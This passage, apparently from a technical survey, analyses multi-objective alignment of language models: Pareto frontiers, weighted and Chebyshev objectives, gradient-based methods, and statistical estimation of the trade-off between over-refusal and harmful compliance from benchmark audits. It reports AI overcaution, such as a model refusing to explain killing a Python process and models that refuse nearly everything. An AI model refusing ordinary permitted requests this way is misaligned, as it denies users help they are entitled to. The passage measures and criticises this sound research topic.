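So the common claim is false if training can choose among all randomised policies, the objectives are expected scores, and the optimisation is exact. It can hold when any of these conditions fails. A buyer who must choose one of three finished systems cannot mix B and C. A single neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to imitate the mixture, so the scores it can reach can have dents, although a developer who can run both networks gets the mixture anyway. Li, Ju and Shroff note that the RLHF objective is concave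 over all policies but not over a network's parameters. Safety against an intruder who resends refused requests is not an expected score, for the reason given in the previous section. And a training run that stops early or settles in a poor region may miss a point that exact optimisation with the same weights would reach.

Even where the claim fails, a sweep over weights can leave large gaps. At w = 1/3, B, C and every mixture of them tie at 80. A slightly higher weight selects B alone and a slightly lower one selects C alone, so a grid of weights will probably show only those two ends. The KL penalty makes the switch more gradual. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, one scoring like B and the other like C, which the base model gives equally often. With β = 5, the formula implies that the best model gives the B-like response 73 per cent of the time at w = 0.5 and 31 per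 cent at w = 0.2. Without the penalty, the figures would be 100 and 0 per cent.

The Chebyshev form's guarantee applies to average scores, and it can fail when the formula is applied to each response separately. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) defines scalarisation as a score for each response, which training then averages. Suppose a prompt allows responses at (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40), with the ideal at (100, 100). Under equal weights, the third response has the smallest worst gap from the ideal, so training on the response-level score selects it. Alternating equally between the other two would average (50, 50), which is better on both objectives. Applying the formula to the average scores avoids this error but requires estimating those averages during training.

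Most of the evidence that dents matter in practice comes from research outside language models. *GraphAllocBench* found that a smoothed Chebyshev score gave the most robust hypervolume on strongly dented frontiers.

### Covering the range with fewer or cheaper runs

**Interpolating parameters.** Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs one run per objective. The developer trains one copy of the base model on helpfulness alone and another on harmlessness alone, giving parameters θ₁ and θ₂. For any preference α between 0 and 1, the developer then builds a model with parameters

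θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

and scores it. No further training is necessary, so a hundred values of α cost little more than five. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, describes the result as an approximation to the frontier. It should not be confused with the random mixture of B and C, whose average scores lie on the line between theirs. A network with averaged parameters is a new model, which may score above or below that line. Yong Lin and colleagues used the same operation in 2024 against the alignment tax: they averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, and moved along the trade-off between reward and retained abilities by changing the proportions.

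**MODPO.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model straight from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without generating new text or training a reward model. MODPO extends it to weighted objectives. Suppose people compared pairs for helpfulness, and a reward model r_s already exists for safety. Rearranging the formula for the best model under weights w and 1 − w gives

w r_h + (1 − w) r_s = β log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

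Subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one removes the last term, and the implied difference in helpfulness is

Δr_h = [ β Δlog(π/π₀) − (1 − w) Δr_s ] / w.

Training adjusts π until these differences predict people's choices. The safety term is a margin. If the response that people found more helpful is also less safe, Δr_s is negative and the margin already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns a weaker tendency to produce that response. Each weighting still needs its own training run, but that run takes less compute than RLHF.

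**Conditioning on preferences.** A single model can also learn the whole range of trade-offs. In Rewards-in-Context, the developer scores every response in a dataset with all the reward models, writes the scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. A user later writes the desired scores into the prompt. Choosing these scores is difficult because combinations beyond the frontier are impossible. Gu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, criticise the rule Rewards-in-Context uses to translate preferences into scores. The rule assigns the highest score found in the dataset to any objective with more than an equal share of the weight, so with two objectives, weights of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same target score for the favoured objective.

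ParetoHqD treats a preference as a direction in the space of rewards. It selects the undominated responses from a dataset, adds the next layer of responses if there are too few, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on those nearest to the chosen direction. It then generates new responses and repeats the selection. Dominance is hard to interpret here because the method compares responses to different prompts. A friendly answer to a harmless question can dominate the best possible answer to a dangerous one, even though the two are never alternative answers to the same prompt.

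HaM, a method that Mukherjee and colleagues published in 2024, trains several models to maximise the hypervolume they cover together, without needing preference weights in advance. The earlier example shows how this objective spreads the models out. Measured from (0, 0), an extra point of helpfulness for A adds 60 units of area, while an extra point of safety adds only 10. The figures are reversed for C, so A and C are drawn towards opposite ends of the frontier. B gains 20 units from an extra point of either. Two identical models cover no more than one. Small improvements to a dominated system such as D also add nothing, so hypervolume alone gives no direction for improving it.

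### Following several gradients at once

A weighted sum can lower an objective that has a positive weight. Lu and Jiang show that, for a small training step, an objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. With two objectives and weights w₁ and w₂, the deciding quantity for the first is

w₁ Var(r₁) + w₂ Cov(r₁, r₂).

Suppose accuracy has variance 0.04 across a model's responses, conciseness has variance 0.09, and their covariance is −0.05. With weights of 0.5 each, accuracy's covariance with the weighted sum is 0.020 − 0.025 = −0.005, so training on the sum makes the model less accurate.

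Gradient methods look for a step that improves every objective. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of these gradients as its step. In a model with two parameters and gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the step (0.7, 0.2), which improves the first objective and worsens the second. MGDA's weights of 7/13 and 6/13 give the step (0.31, 0.46), which improves both by the same amount. When the shortest average has length zero, no step improves every objective and the algorithm stops.

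Equal progress on every objective is not always desirable. Li and colleagues point out that when harmlessness is already nearly as good as it can be, its short gradient dominates the choice of step and slows progress on helpfulness. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest weighted average. To save memory, they use only the gradients of the network's last layer. A variant for user preferences, P-GAPO, instead adds up the normalised gradients using the user's weights. The resulting step is not guaranteed to improve every objective. For example, if two gradients point 120 degrees apart, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 worsen the second objective.

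*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which starts from the weighted gradient of DPO losses and adds a correction towards the objective that would otherwise gain least. In the paper's trials, the correction could push too far towards objectives the user cared little about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective.

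Calculating a separate gradient for each objective takes a lot of compute when a model has billions of parameters. PAMA, from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025), works instead with advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero, then finds the weighted average of the resulting values that is closest to zero. For a single response, that average is the smallest value. The model therefore learns most from responses that beat expectations on every objective, and nothing from a response that fails to beat them on even one. By He and Maghsudi's count, choosing the weights for ten objectives takes about 10 operations, compared with about 10¹² for older methods. The model then still has to go through an ordinary training step.

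### Why a stationary point can lie short of the frontier

Several of these methods come with a proof that training converges to a Pareto stationary point. At such a point no small change of the parameters improves all objectives to first order. Equivalently, there are weights λᵢ, non-negative and adding up to 1, with

λ₁∇J₁(θ) + … + λₖ∇Jₖ(θ) = 0.

Every Pareto-optimal model satisfies this condition if its scores change smoothly with unrestricted parameters, but not every model that satisfies it is Pareto-optimal. For example, if every small change to D, which scores (70, 70), lowers both scores, then D is stationary, even though B scores (80, 80) with very different parameters. Stationarity can be an even weaker test when the gradient for harmlessness is zero, because putting all the weight on harmlessness then satisfies the equation, however unhelpful the model is. A model that has learned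 to refuse nearly everything could therefore be stationary.

Published descriptions sometimes fail to distinguish Pareto stationarity from Pareto optimality. In their abstract, He and Maghsudi describe a Pareto stationary point as one where no objective can improve without harming another, which is the definition of optimality. Their proof also concerns the objectives with negative advantages removed, and a model that is stationary for those may still be able to improve on the original rewards. Li and colleagues correctly explain that stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, but they promise convergence to a Pareto-optimal solution in their abstract.

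The guarantee doesn't favour gradient methods over weighted sums either, so any advantage has to be shown in experiments. When ordinary training on a weighted sum reaches a point where the gradient of the sum is zero, the weights in the sum satisfy the equation above. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's limits are both stationary for the weighted loss and Pareto stationary, but the first property implies the second.

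### What the comparisons found

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B after ordinary instruction training. They used a helpfulness reward model and a harm model from *Safe RLHF*, each built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, both for training and for scoring responses to about 8,200 test prompts. The methods they compared with GAPO included Fast RL, which adjusts the weights on the rewards during training. Higher is better in both columns, and the scores have no natural maximum.

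| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA, Fast RL and Safe RLHF. Together with the two specialised models, they form the attained frontier. Each of these four models also beats every mixture of the other three, so the table contains no case like F, and each maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

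Safe RLHF's poor result reflects its limit more than its algorithm. The model's average harmlessness score was 1.78 before training, so it already met the constraint, which requires only a score of at least zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and gave harmlessness little weight. A stricter limit would have required a different trade-off, and testing a single limit does not trace the frontier the method could reach.

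They traced a frontier for each of P-GAPO, MORLHF and rewarded soups, using weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO was mostly better than MORLHF at the two balanced weightings and slightly worse at the two extreme ones. Rewarded soups needs fewer training runs, but both other methods dominated it throughout.

On a second set of prompts, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 on helpfulness, while the two GAPO models scored 12.56 and 12.87 according to the same reward model. A model that exactly maximised helpfulness on these prompts would score at least as high as any other, so the specialised model's training fell short of exact optimisation. None of the models had trained on these prompts, so part of the gap may come from differences in how well they generalise. Either way, a frontier drawn through the specialised model would have understated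 how much helpfulness is achievable.

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two other methods that learn directly from preference pairs, a weighted sum of DPO losses and the newer AMoPO. They used five weightings and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One task was to write summaries that are good but short. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. RACO had the outermost frontier on both models tested on this task. However, the comparison measured how strongly each model favoured the right summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, not the quality of the summaries it wrote.

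For helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues plotted scores from two judge models and also asked GPT-5.1 to choose between responses, prioritizing harmlessness. At equal weights, RACO won between 47 and 71 per cent of comparisons, and less than half in three of the eight pairings of model and rival method. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it won more than half in all eight. They attribute the weaker results to the judge's priorities, since RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. That explanation is reasonable, but it puts RACO at a different point on the trade-off, so the results can't count as evidence of dominance. Chen and colleagues also tuned RACO's correction strength separately for each group of models.

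Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison, testing nine ways of combining objectives on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In their main test, models solved maths problems from the MATH-500 collection and earned rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved, and 18 of those 19 were on two Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 0.535 when trained for accuracy alone, but 0.359 when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum improved another objective while lowering accuracy. The base model therefore mattered at least as much as the algorithm, and a ranking of methods on one model may not hold on another.

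Their own method, COVER, tracks the covariance between an objective's reward and how strongly training reinforces each response, and raises the objective's weight whenever that covariance is below a chosen target. At the highest target they tried, the covariance for accuracy never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step, to 74 per cent of the total. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, final accuracy was higher than with the plain weighted sum (0.435 against 0.358) but conciseness was lower (0.859 against 0.959), so neither result dominates the other. In a single run, the smoothed Chebyshev method ended with slightly higher accuracy than COVER (0.44 against 0.42), but its responses were three to four times as long.

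PAMA failed to learn on both small models in Lu and Jiang's tests. But He and Maghsudi had reported that it clearly beat MORLHF and a version of MGDA on GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, with rewards such as positive sentiment, humour, harmlessness and length. The failure could come from Lu and Jiang's reimplementation, but it could also come from the method itself. PAMA learns only from responses that beat expectations on every objective, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly any response can do that for conciseness, because the conciseness reward starts at its maximum.

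### When the same reward models train and judge

In the GAPO table, one algorithm raised two proxy rewards further than its rivals did, on prompts it had not trained on. This is a real result about optimisation, but it doesn't establish that people would find the new responses more helpful or less harmful, because a judge that shares the training rewards' errors will score exploiting those errors as progress. The comparison also requires the trained models to have similar KL divergence from the base model. Otherwise the winner may have gained more reward only by diverging further, along the same curve of reward against divergence as its rivals.

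Li and colleagues checked their result with GPT-4o, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO still beat Safe RLHF. The reward models had scored the two versions of GAPO closely, with each ahead on one objective, but GPT-4o rated the version that divides by length far higher. Changing the judge therefore reordered two models on the attained frontier. The judge models in Chen and colleagues' safety test are separate from the training procedure, but they come from the same benchmark as the preference data and may share its mistakes. Accuracy on maths problems is a safer measure because the correct answer doesn't depend on a learned judge. Lu and Jiang saw most methods decline on that objective.

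## Estimating the frontier from benchmark scores of existing systems

Few people can train one model many times to see which trade-offs it allows. A cheaper method is to collect benchmark scores for existing models and find the ones that no other model dominates. These models form the attained frontier. Because they differ in base model, size and training method, the frontier shows what developers have achieved collectively but gives little evidence of what any one of them could do next. It also depends on which models were tested and on random variation in their scores.

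### Two sets of prompts

The method needs harmless prompts that look risky, to measure the over-refusal rate, and harmful prompts, to measure the harmful-compliance rate. XSTest has 250 prompts of the first kind and 200 of the second, many of them written as contrasts to the harmless ones. One harmless prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama-2 refused it with the explanation that it could not help harm any living being. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe requests, but only 655 harmful ones.

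Each model then becomes a point on a plane with one error rate on each axis. Lower is better on both, so the ideal point is (0, 0). Either set alone would be misleading, since a model can get a perfect score on the harmless prompts by answering everything, or on the harmful prompts by refusing everything.

Estimates of over-refusal and harmful compliance rates are rarely equally precise. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error on OR-Bench is about 0.1 percentage points for over-refusal and 1.2 for harmful compliance.

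### The 2026 audit

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the audit that supplied the Airavata example in the first section, covers 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and include some from China, Europe, the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, the audit used ToxiGen, which has about 251,000 prompts, half of them hateful, on 13 social groups, and BOLD, which has 7,201 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Each model answered at temperature zero, always choosing the most probable next word, and together they produced over 7.1 million responses.

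Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Only unsafe compliance counts towards the harmful-compliance rate, so a model isn't penalised for engaging with a harmful prompt by correcting its premise. The main results use Llama-3.3-70B's labels. Here are the rates for seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful compliance, XSTest |
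|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 13.79 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.00 | 12.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 | 8.89 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 | 0.00 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 1.56 | 8.67 |

The auditors report that over-refusal on OR-Bench ranges from 0.26% to 40.70% and that its correlation with harmful compliance is −0.032 (p = 0.89). But their full table lists 22 models, three of which have over-refusal rates below 0.26%. Leaving out Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, reproduces the published correlation, so the auditors may have excluded that model.

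On OR-Bench, only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are undominated in the full table. Qwen-2.5-32B dominates 19 of the other 21 models. Mistral-7B is on the frontier because its over-refusal rate is 0.13 percentage points lower than Qwen-2.5-32B's, although it complies with almost 14% of harmful prompts. The auditors' stated test excludes a model only if a rival is lower on both rates, so it would also admit the four other models with a harmful-compliance rate of zero. One of these, Llama-2-7B, has an over-refusal rate of 10.38%, about sixty times that of Qwen-2.5-32B. On XSTest, only Qwen-2.5-72B has a rate of zero on both axes, so it dominates every other model.

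The XSTest figures need correcting before anyone uses them to measure distances. All are multiples of 1/450, which suggests the auditors divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 harmless or 200 harmful ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 19 of 250 harmless prompts, or 7.6%. The error would not change which models dominate others, because it scales each rate by the same factor for every model.

The choice of benchmark matters far more. Airavata refuses more harmless prompts than any other model on OR-Bench but very few on XSTest, even after the correction. Teuken-7B, a European model, has the highest over-refusal rate on XSTest and a moderate one on OR-Bench.

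The choice of judge matters mainly for harmful compliance. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful prompts according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that added a disclaimer or helped only indirectly. To compare the judges, one of the auditors read 50 XSTest responses described as disagreements and sided with Llama-3.3-70B in 47 cases and Qwen-2.5-32B in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, which is impossible if the judges' labels differed in every case. The check therefore provides little evidence about which judge to trust on difficult cases.

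The audit also reports results by social group, which show differences that an overall rate hides. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people. Airavata complied with 4.22% of the hateful prompts overall but 8.99% of those about mental disability. The auditors conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. But in their results, DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest harmful-compliance rates for the two disability categories.

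They also found that models from one family behave alike across sizes and generations, which they attribute to post-training. With so few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant. Their description of Qwen as more permissive of harmful compliance is hard to reconcile with the Qwen-2.5 models' rates, which are among the lowest in the table.

### A trade-off that the correlation does not show

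The auditors interpret the near-zero correlation as evidence that over-refusal and harmful compliance are independent failures. With only 21 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction. The estimate is also sensitive to one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation across the remaining models in the table is about −0.38 (p ≈ 0.09).

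A more basic problem is that a correlation across models doesn't measure what happens when someone makes one model more cautious. Suppose a developer can switch each of two models between a strict and a lenient setting.

| Model and setting | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| P, strict | 21 | 11 |
| P, lenient | 11 | 21 |
| Q, strict | 11 | 1 |
| Q, lenient | 1 | 11 |

Within each model, changing the setting lowers one error rate by ten points and raises the other by ten. Yet the correlation between the two error rates across the four rows is exactly zero. Q distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than P, so Q has lower rates of both errors, which raises the correlation. The choice of setting lowers it by the same amount. A comparison of many finished models mixes these two effects.

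Researchers can separate them by intervening on a single model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) added a vector associated with refusal to a model's internal activations while it generated a response. They tested 11 vectors, one for each of 11 kinds of refusal, on versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that each original model refused half of each set.

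With Gemma, the vectors raised refusal of harmful prompts from 50% to between 92% and 100%, and refusal of harmless prompts to between 93% and 100%. The share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%, so the extra refusals fell about equally on both sets. Most vectors had the same effect on Llama and Qwen. At the reported strengths, most refusal rates are close to their ceiling, where the two rates must converge. But both rates also rose together when Joad and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a related set of vectors. This is direct evidence of a trade-off within one model, at least for this crude way of making it more cautious. It doesn't show that a more selective method would face the same trade-off.

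A change of language can produce a similar shift. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the same tasks in English and Korean. The closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused 61.2% of the harmful prompts in English and 65.9% in Korean. They refused 7.0% of the harmless prompts in English and 11.3% in Korean. When they answered, 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful content in Korean.

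### Harder prompts and a missing axis

In the audit, several Qwen models sit almost in the ideal corner. Lee and colleagues found theirs empty. Their benchmark has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaked military information. Each task pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Most of the harmful prompts use tricks such as role-play or scrambled text, and each comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what the response reveals. The risk score for a response is

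r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the response contains the harmful content in question i, and wᵢ is a severity weight from 1 to 3. A refusal scores zero. If the weights are 3, 3, 1 and 1 and the response reveals only the first item, its risk score is 3/8, or 37.5%.

Average risk scores ranged from about 6% to 51%. No model had both a risk score below 15% and an over-refusal rate below 2%. Solar Open, a Korean model, had low risk but refused about 19% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Three other Korean models refused few harmless prompts and had above-median risk.

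Differences in prompt difficulty probably explain much of the contrast with the audit. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly, models complied only 9.6% of the time on average. On direct requests, a model can keep both rates low, so a trade-off hardly shows. The empty corner is still weak evidence about the Pareto frontier, because its boundaries of 15% and 2% are arbitrary and the next model tested could fall inside them. The red-teamers also refined many prompts against Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama models, which puts those families at a disadvantage.

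Two models can look equally good if an evaluation omits an objective on which they differ. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026) compares two ways of making Qwen3-8B resist attacks. The established method trains the model to refuse thousands of harmful requests while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. The new method uses the same kind of adversary but trains the model to disagree with a few dozen statements such as "I insult people". Attacks succeeded at comparable rates against the two resulting models, but on the harmless prompts in a difficult subset of OR-Bench, the established method's model refused 99%, compared with 66% for the new method's model and 53% for the original model.

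The two methods tie on attack success alone, but the new one is clearly better when both objectives are considered together. Merzouk and colleagues describe 66% as close to the original 53%, but a rise of 13 points is roughly six standard errors with about a thousand prompts. They also place their method on a Pareto frontier when comparing it with other versions of the same training. That frontier covers only attack success and a short test of general knowledge, so a model could reach it while refusing most harmless questions that look dangerous.

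### Errors in both directions

Distances to an attained frontier usually come out too small, as the first section explained. Testing more systems reduces this error, but slowly. Byeong Park, Léopold Simar and Christine Weiner showed in 2000 that, under standard conditions, the gap between the staircase frontier and the true one shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−1/k)

for n systems and k objectives. To halve the gap takes four times as many systems with two objectives and eight times as many with three. The result requires that systems keep appearing close to every part of the frontier, which is doubtful if developers all use similar methods.

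Noise has the opposite effect, because a system with lucky scores can appear to lie beyond what is feasible. Suppose 21 systems would all answer 80% of requests correctly in the long run, and each takes a separate test of 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The best of 21 independent normal scores lies on average 1.89 standard errors above the mean, so the top score will be about 85.3%. A typical system then appears to be 5.3 points short of the frontier, even though all 21 are equally accurate. With 20,000 prompts per test, this apparent gap falls to about half a point.

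There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Testing more systems reduces the first error but increases the second, while using more prompts reduces only the second.

### The bootstrap of Simar and Wilson

A bootstrap estimates the error of a statistic by recalculating it on artificial samples. The simplest version draws 21 systems at random from the 21 observed ones, with repetition allowed. This works badly for frontiers because each system appears in about 64% of the samples, so at the point where a system defines the observed frontier, most of the artificial frontiers match it exactly.

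Simar and Paul Wilson proposed a smoothed version in 1998. It uses η, the proportional expansion factor from the second section.

1. Estimate η for every system from the observed frontier, and move each system outwards onto that frontier.
2. Draw a new η for each system from a smoothed distribution of the estimates, with no value below 1, and move the system back inwards by that factor.
3. Build a new frontier from these artificial systems, and measure the real system of interest against it.
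4. Repeat this about 2,000 times.

The artificial frontiers lie inside the observed one for the same reason that the observed one lies inside the true one. If η̂ is the original estimate and η̄ the average over the repetitions, the corrected estimate is

η̂ − (η̄ − η̂) = 2η̂ − η̄.

For a system with an estimate of 1.14 and a bootstrap average of 1.10, the corrected value is 1.18. The spread of the bootstrap estimates gives a confidence interval. Systems on the observed frontier have η̂ = 1 before correction and generally a value above 1 after it, as they should if even the best observed systems fall short of the true frontier.

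This version assumes that the shortfall follows the same distribution whatever a system's mix of strengths, and that the systems are independent draws from one population. The second assumption fails for language models because developers build on one another's work. In the audit, for example, Bllossom-8B is a further-trained Llama 3 model and Silma-9B is based on Gemma. There are therefore fewer independent attempts than models, so the intervals will tend to be too narrow.

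The most serious assumption is that every observed score is exactly right. The procedure corrects only for missing systems, so if a lucky score has already pushed the observed frontier too far out, the correction will push it out further. Resampling also can't account for a training method that no developer in the sample has used.

### Stochastic frontier analysis

Dennis Aigner, Knox Lovell and Peter Schmidt introduced a model in 1977 that allows for noise. Wim Meeusen and Julien van den Broeck published much the same idea that year. For the output yᵢ of firm i, the equation is

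yᵢ = f(xᵢ; β) + vᵢ − uᵢ.

The function f is the frontier, with unknown coefficients β. The noise vᵢ can be positive or negative, and uᵢ is the firm's shortfall, which is never negative. In the standard version, v is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σᵥ. The shortfall u has a half-normal distribution, meaning it is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Both v and u are independent of x and of each other.

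For language models, y could be safety and x could include helpfulness, the number of parameters and the training compute. Noise alone would scatter systems evenly above and below the fitted frontier, while real shortfalls create a longer tail below it. The method uses this asymmetry to tell the two apart. With ε = v − u, σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ² and λ = σᵤ/σᵥ, the density of the combined error is

(2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−ελ/σ),

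where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Analysts choose the values of β, σᵤ and σᵥ that make the observed scores most likely.

They can then estimate the shortfall of a single system with a formula that Schmidt and others published in 1982:

E[u | ε] = m + s φ(m/s)/Φ(m/s), where m = −εσᵤ²/σ² and s = σᵤσᵥ/σ.

Suppose σᵤ is 4 points and σᵥ is 3. A system that scores 5 points below the fitted frontier has an expected shortfall of 3.6 points, with the other 1.4 attributed to bad luck. A system that scores 2 points above the frontier still has an expected shortfall of 1.5 points, because only good luck can put a score above the frontier.

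The model makes strong assumptions. The analyst has to choose the shape of f, and fitting a straight line to a curved frontier will produce false shortfalls. The half-normal distribution implies that most systems are close to the frontier, which nobody has established for language models. Helpfulness is also a poor explanatory variable because it is unlikely to be independent of u and v. The same training decisions determine both helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness is measured with error. The noise in error rates near zero isn't normally distributed, and five of the 22 models in the audit's table have a harmful-compliance rate of exactly zero on OR-Bench.

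With only a few dozen systems, the observed errors can easily have their longer tail above the fitted line by chance. The best-fitting σᵤ is then zero, and the analysis places every system on the frontier. Unlike economists, evaluators of language models can repeat a test to estimate σᵥ directly. Repeating the test would not remove errors that all systems share, such as those caused by a lenient judge.

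### The number of objectives

The more objectives an evaluator adds, the easier it is for a system to be undominated. Suppose n systems have independent scores on two objectives, with no ties. Rank them from best to worst on the first. The system in place i is undominated only if it beats the i − 1 systems above it on the second objective, which has a probability of 1/i. The expected number of undominated systems is therefore

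1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about 3.6 for 21 systems. Call this sum Hₙ. With three objectives, the system in place i has to be undominated among the first i on the remaining two, which has a probability of Hᵢ/i. Adding these up for 21 systems gives about 7.4. Applying the same step again gives the last two columns.

| Objectives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected undominated systems out of 21 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 14.7 |

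With five independent objectives, most systems are on the frontier by chance alone. Real objectives are seldom independent. Fewer systems are on the frontier when those that score well on one objective tend to score well on the others, and all of them are on it when two objectives trade off perfectly.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports figures in which adding one objective more than doubles the number of models on the frontier. Two models are undominated on OR-Bench's two rates, and five are undominated when over-refusal on ToxiGen is included as a third objective. One of the added models is DeepSeek-R1-32B, which complies with 15.69% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts but refuses fewer of ToxiGen's harmless prompts than any other model.

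Data envelopment analysis has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues applied it to 14 language models in 2022. With three independent measures, about six of 14 models would be undominated by chance. Some of those six, but not all, would be dominated by a mixture of other models. A common rule of thumb is to have at least three times as many systems as inputs and outputs combined, which would limit a comparison of 14 models to four measures. The models in the 2022 study are long out of date, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

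### A sound procedure

An evaluator should choose only a few objectives before seeing any results, then decide how large a difference matters. If half a point of over-refusal is too small to matter, Mistral-7B's 0.13-point advantage over Qwen-2.5-32B doesn't count, and OR-Bench has one model on its frontier. Without such a margin, models will stay on a large benchmark's frontier because of differences that no user would notice.

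**Repeated runs.** Models usually give varied answers in ordinary use, so one answer per prompt at temperature zero can miss behaviour that users would meet. With n prompts and m runs of each, the standard error of a rate is

√( (σₚ² + σᵣ²/m) / n ),

where σₚ² is the variance between prompts and σᵣ² the variance between runs of one prompt. If these are 0.06 and 0.03, then 200 prompts with one run each give a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten runs of each prompt reduce it to 1.8, while 400 prompts with one run each reduce it to 1.5. New prompts are therefore usually worth more than repeated runs. A claim about a training method, as opposed to one trained model, also requires repeating the training. Merzouk and colleagues did this eight times for their main comparison.

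Each system's position on the plane is uncertain along both axes. If the two rates come from separate sets of prompts, a 97.5% interval for each gives a rectangular confidence region that contains the true position about 95% of the time. The audit's intervals are too narrow when it finds no harmful answers, because it then reports a harmful-compliance rate of 0.00 plus or minus 0.00. Zero harmful answers to 655 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, and zero on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts with a rate of up to about 1.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of 0.16% on OR-Bench represents about one harmful answer, which is no real evidence that it is less safe than a model with none.

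To compare two systems, it is better to analyse the difference between them on the same prompts. Suppose one model refuses 25 of 250 harmless prompts, another refuses 15, and 12 of those refusals are on the same prompts. Thirteen prompts then count against the first model alone and three against the second alone. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of

√(13 + 3 − 10²/250) / 250 ≈ 1.6 points.

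Treating the two results as independent would give 2.4 points and hide a difference that is probably real.

For the frontier as a whole, the evaluator can resample the prompts many times, find the undominated systems each time, and report how often each one appears. Being undominated in 95% of the samples is much stronger evidence that a system is on the frontier than being undominated in 40%. However, resampling can't produce failures for a system that had none, so systems with a failure rate of zero need a separate allowance for uncertainty, such as the upper limits above. Resampling is worthwhile even for two systems, because if they are identical and their scores have independent noise, half the time one will still appear to dominate the other.

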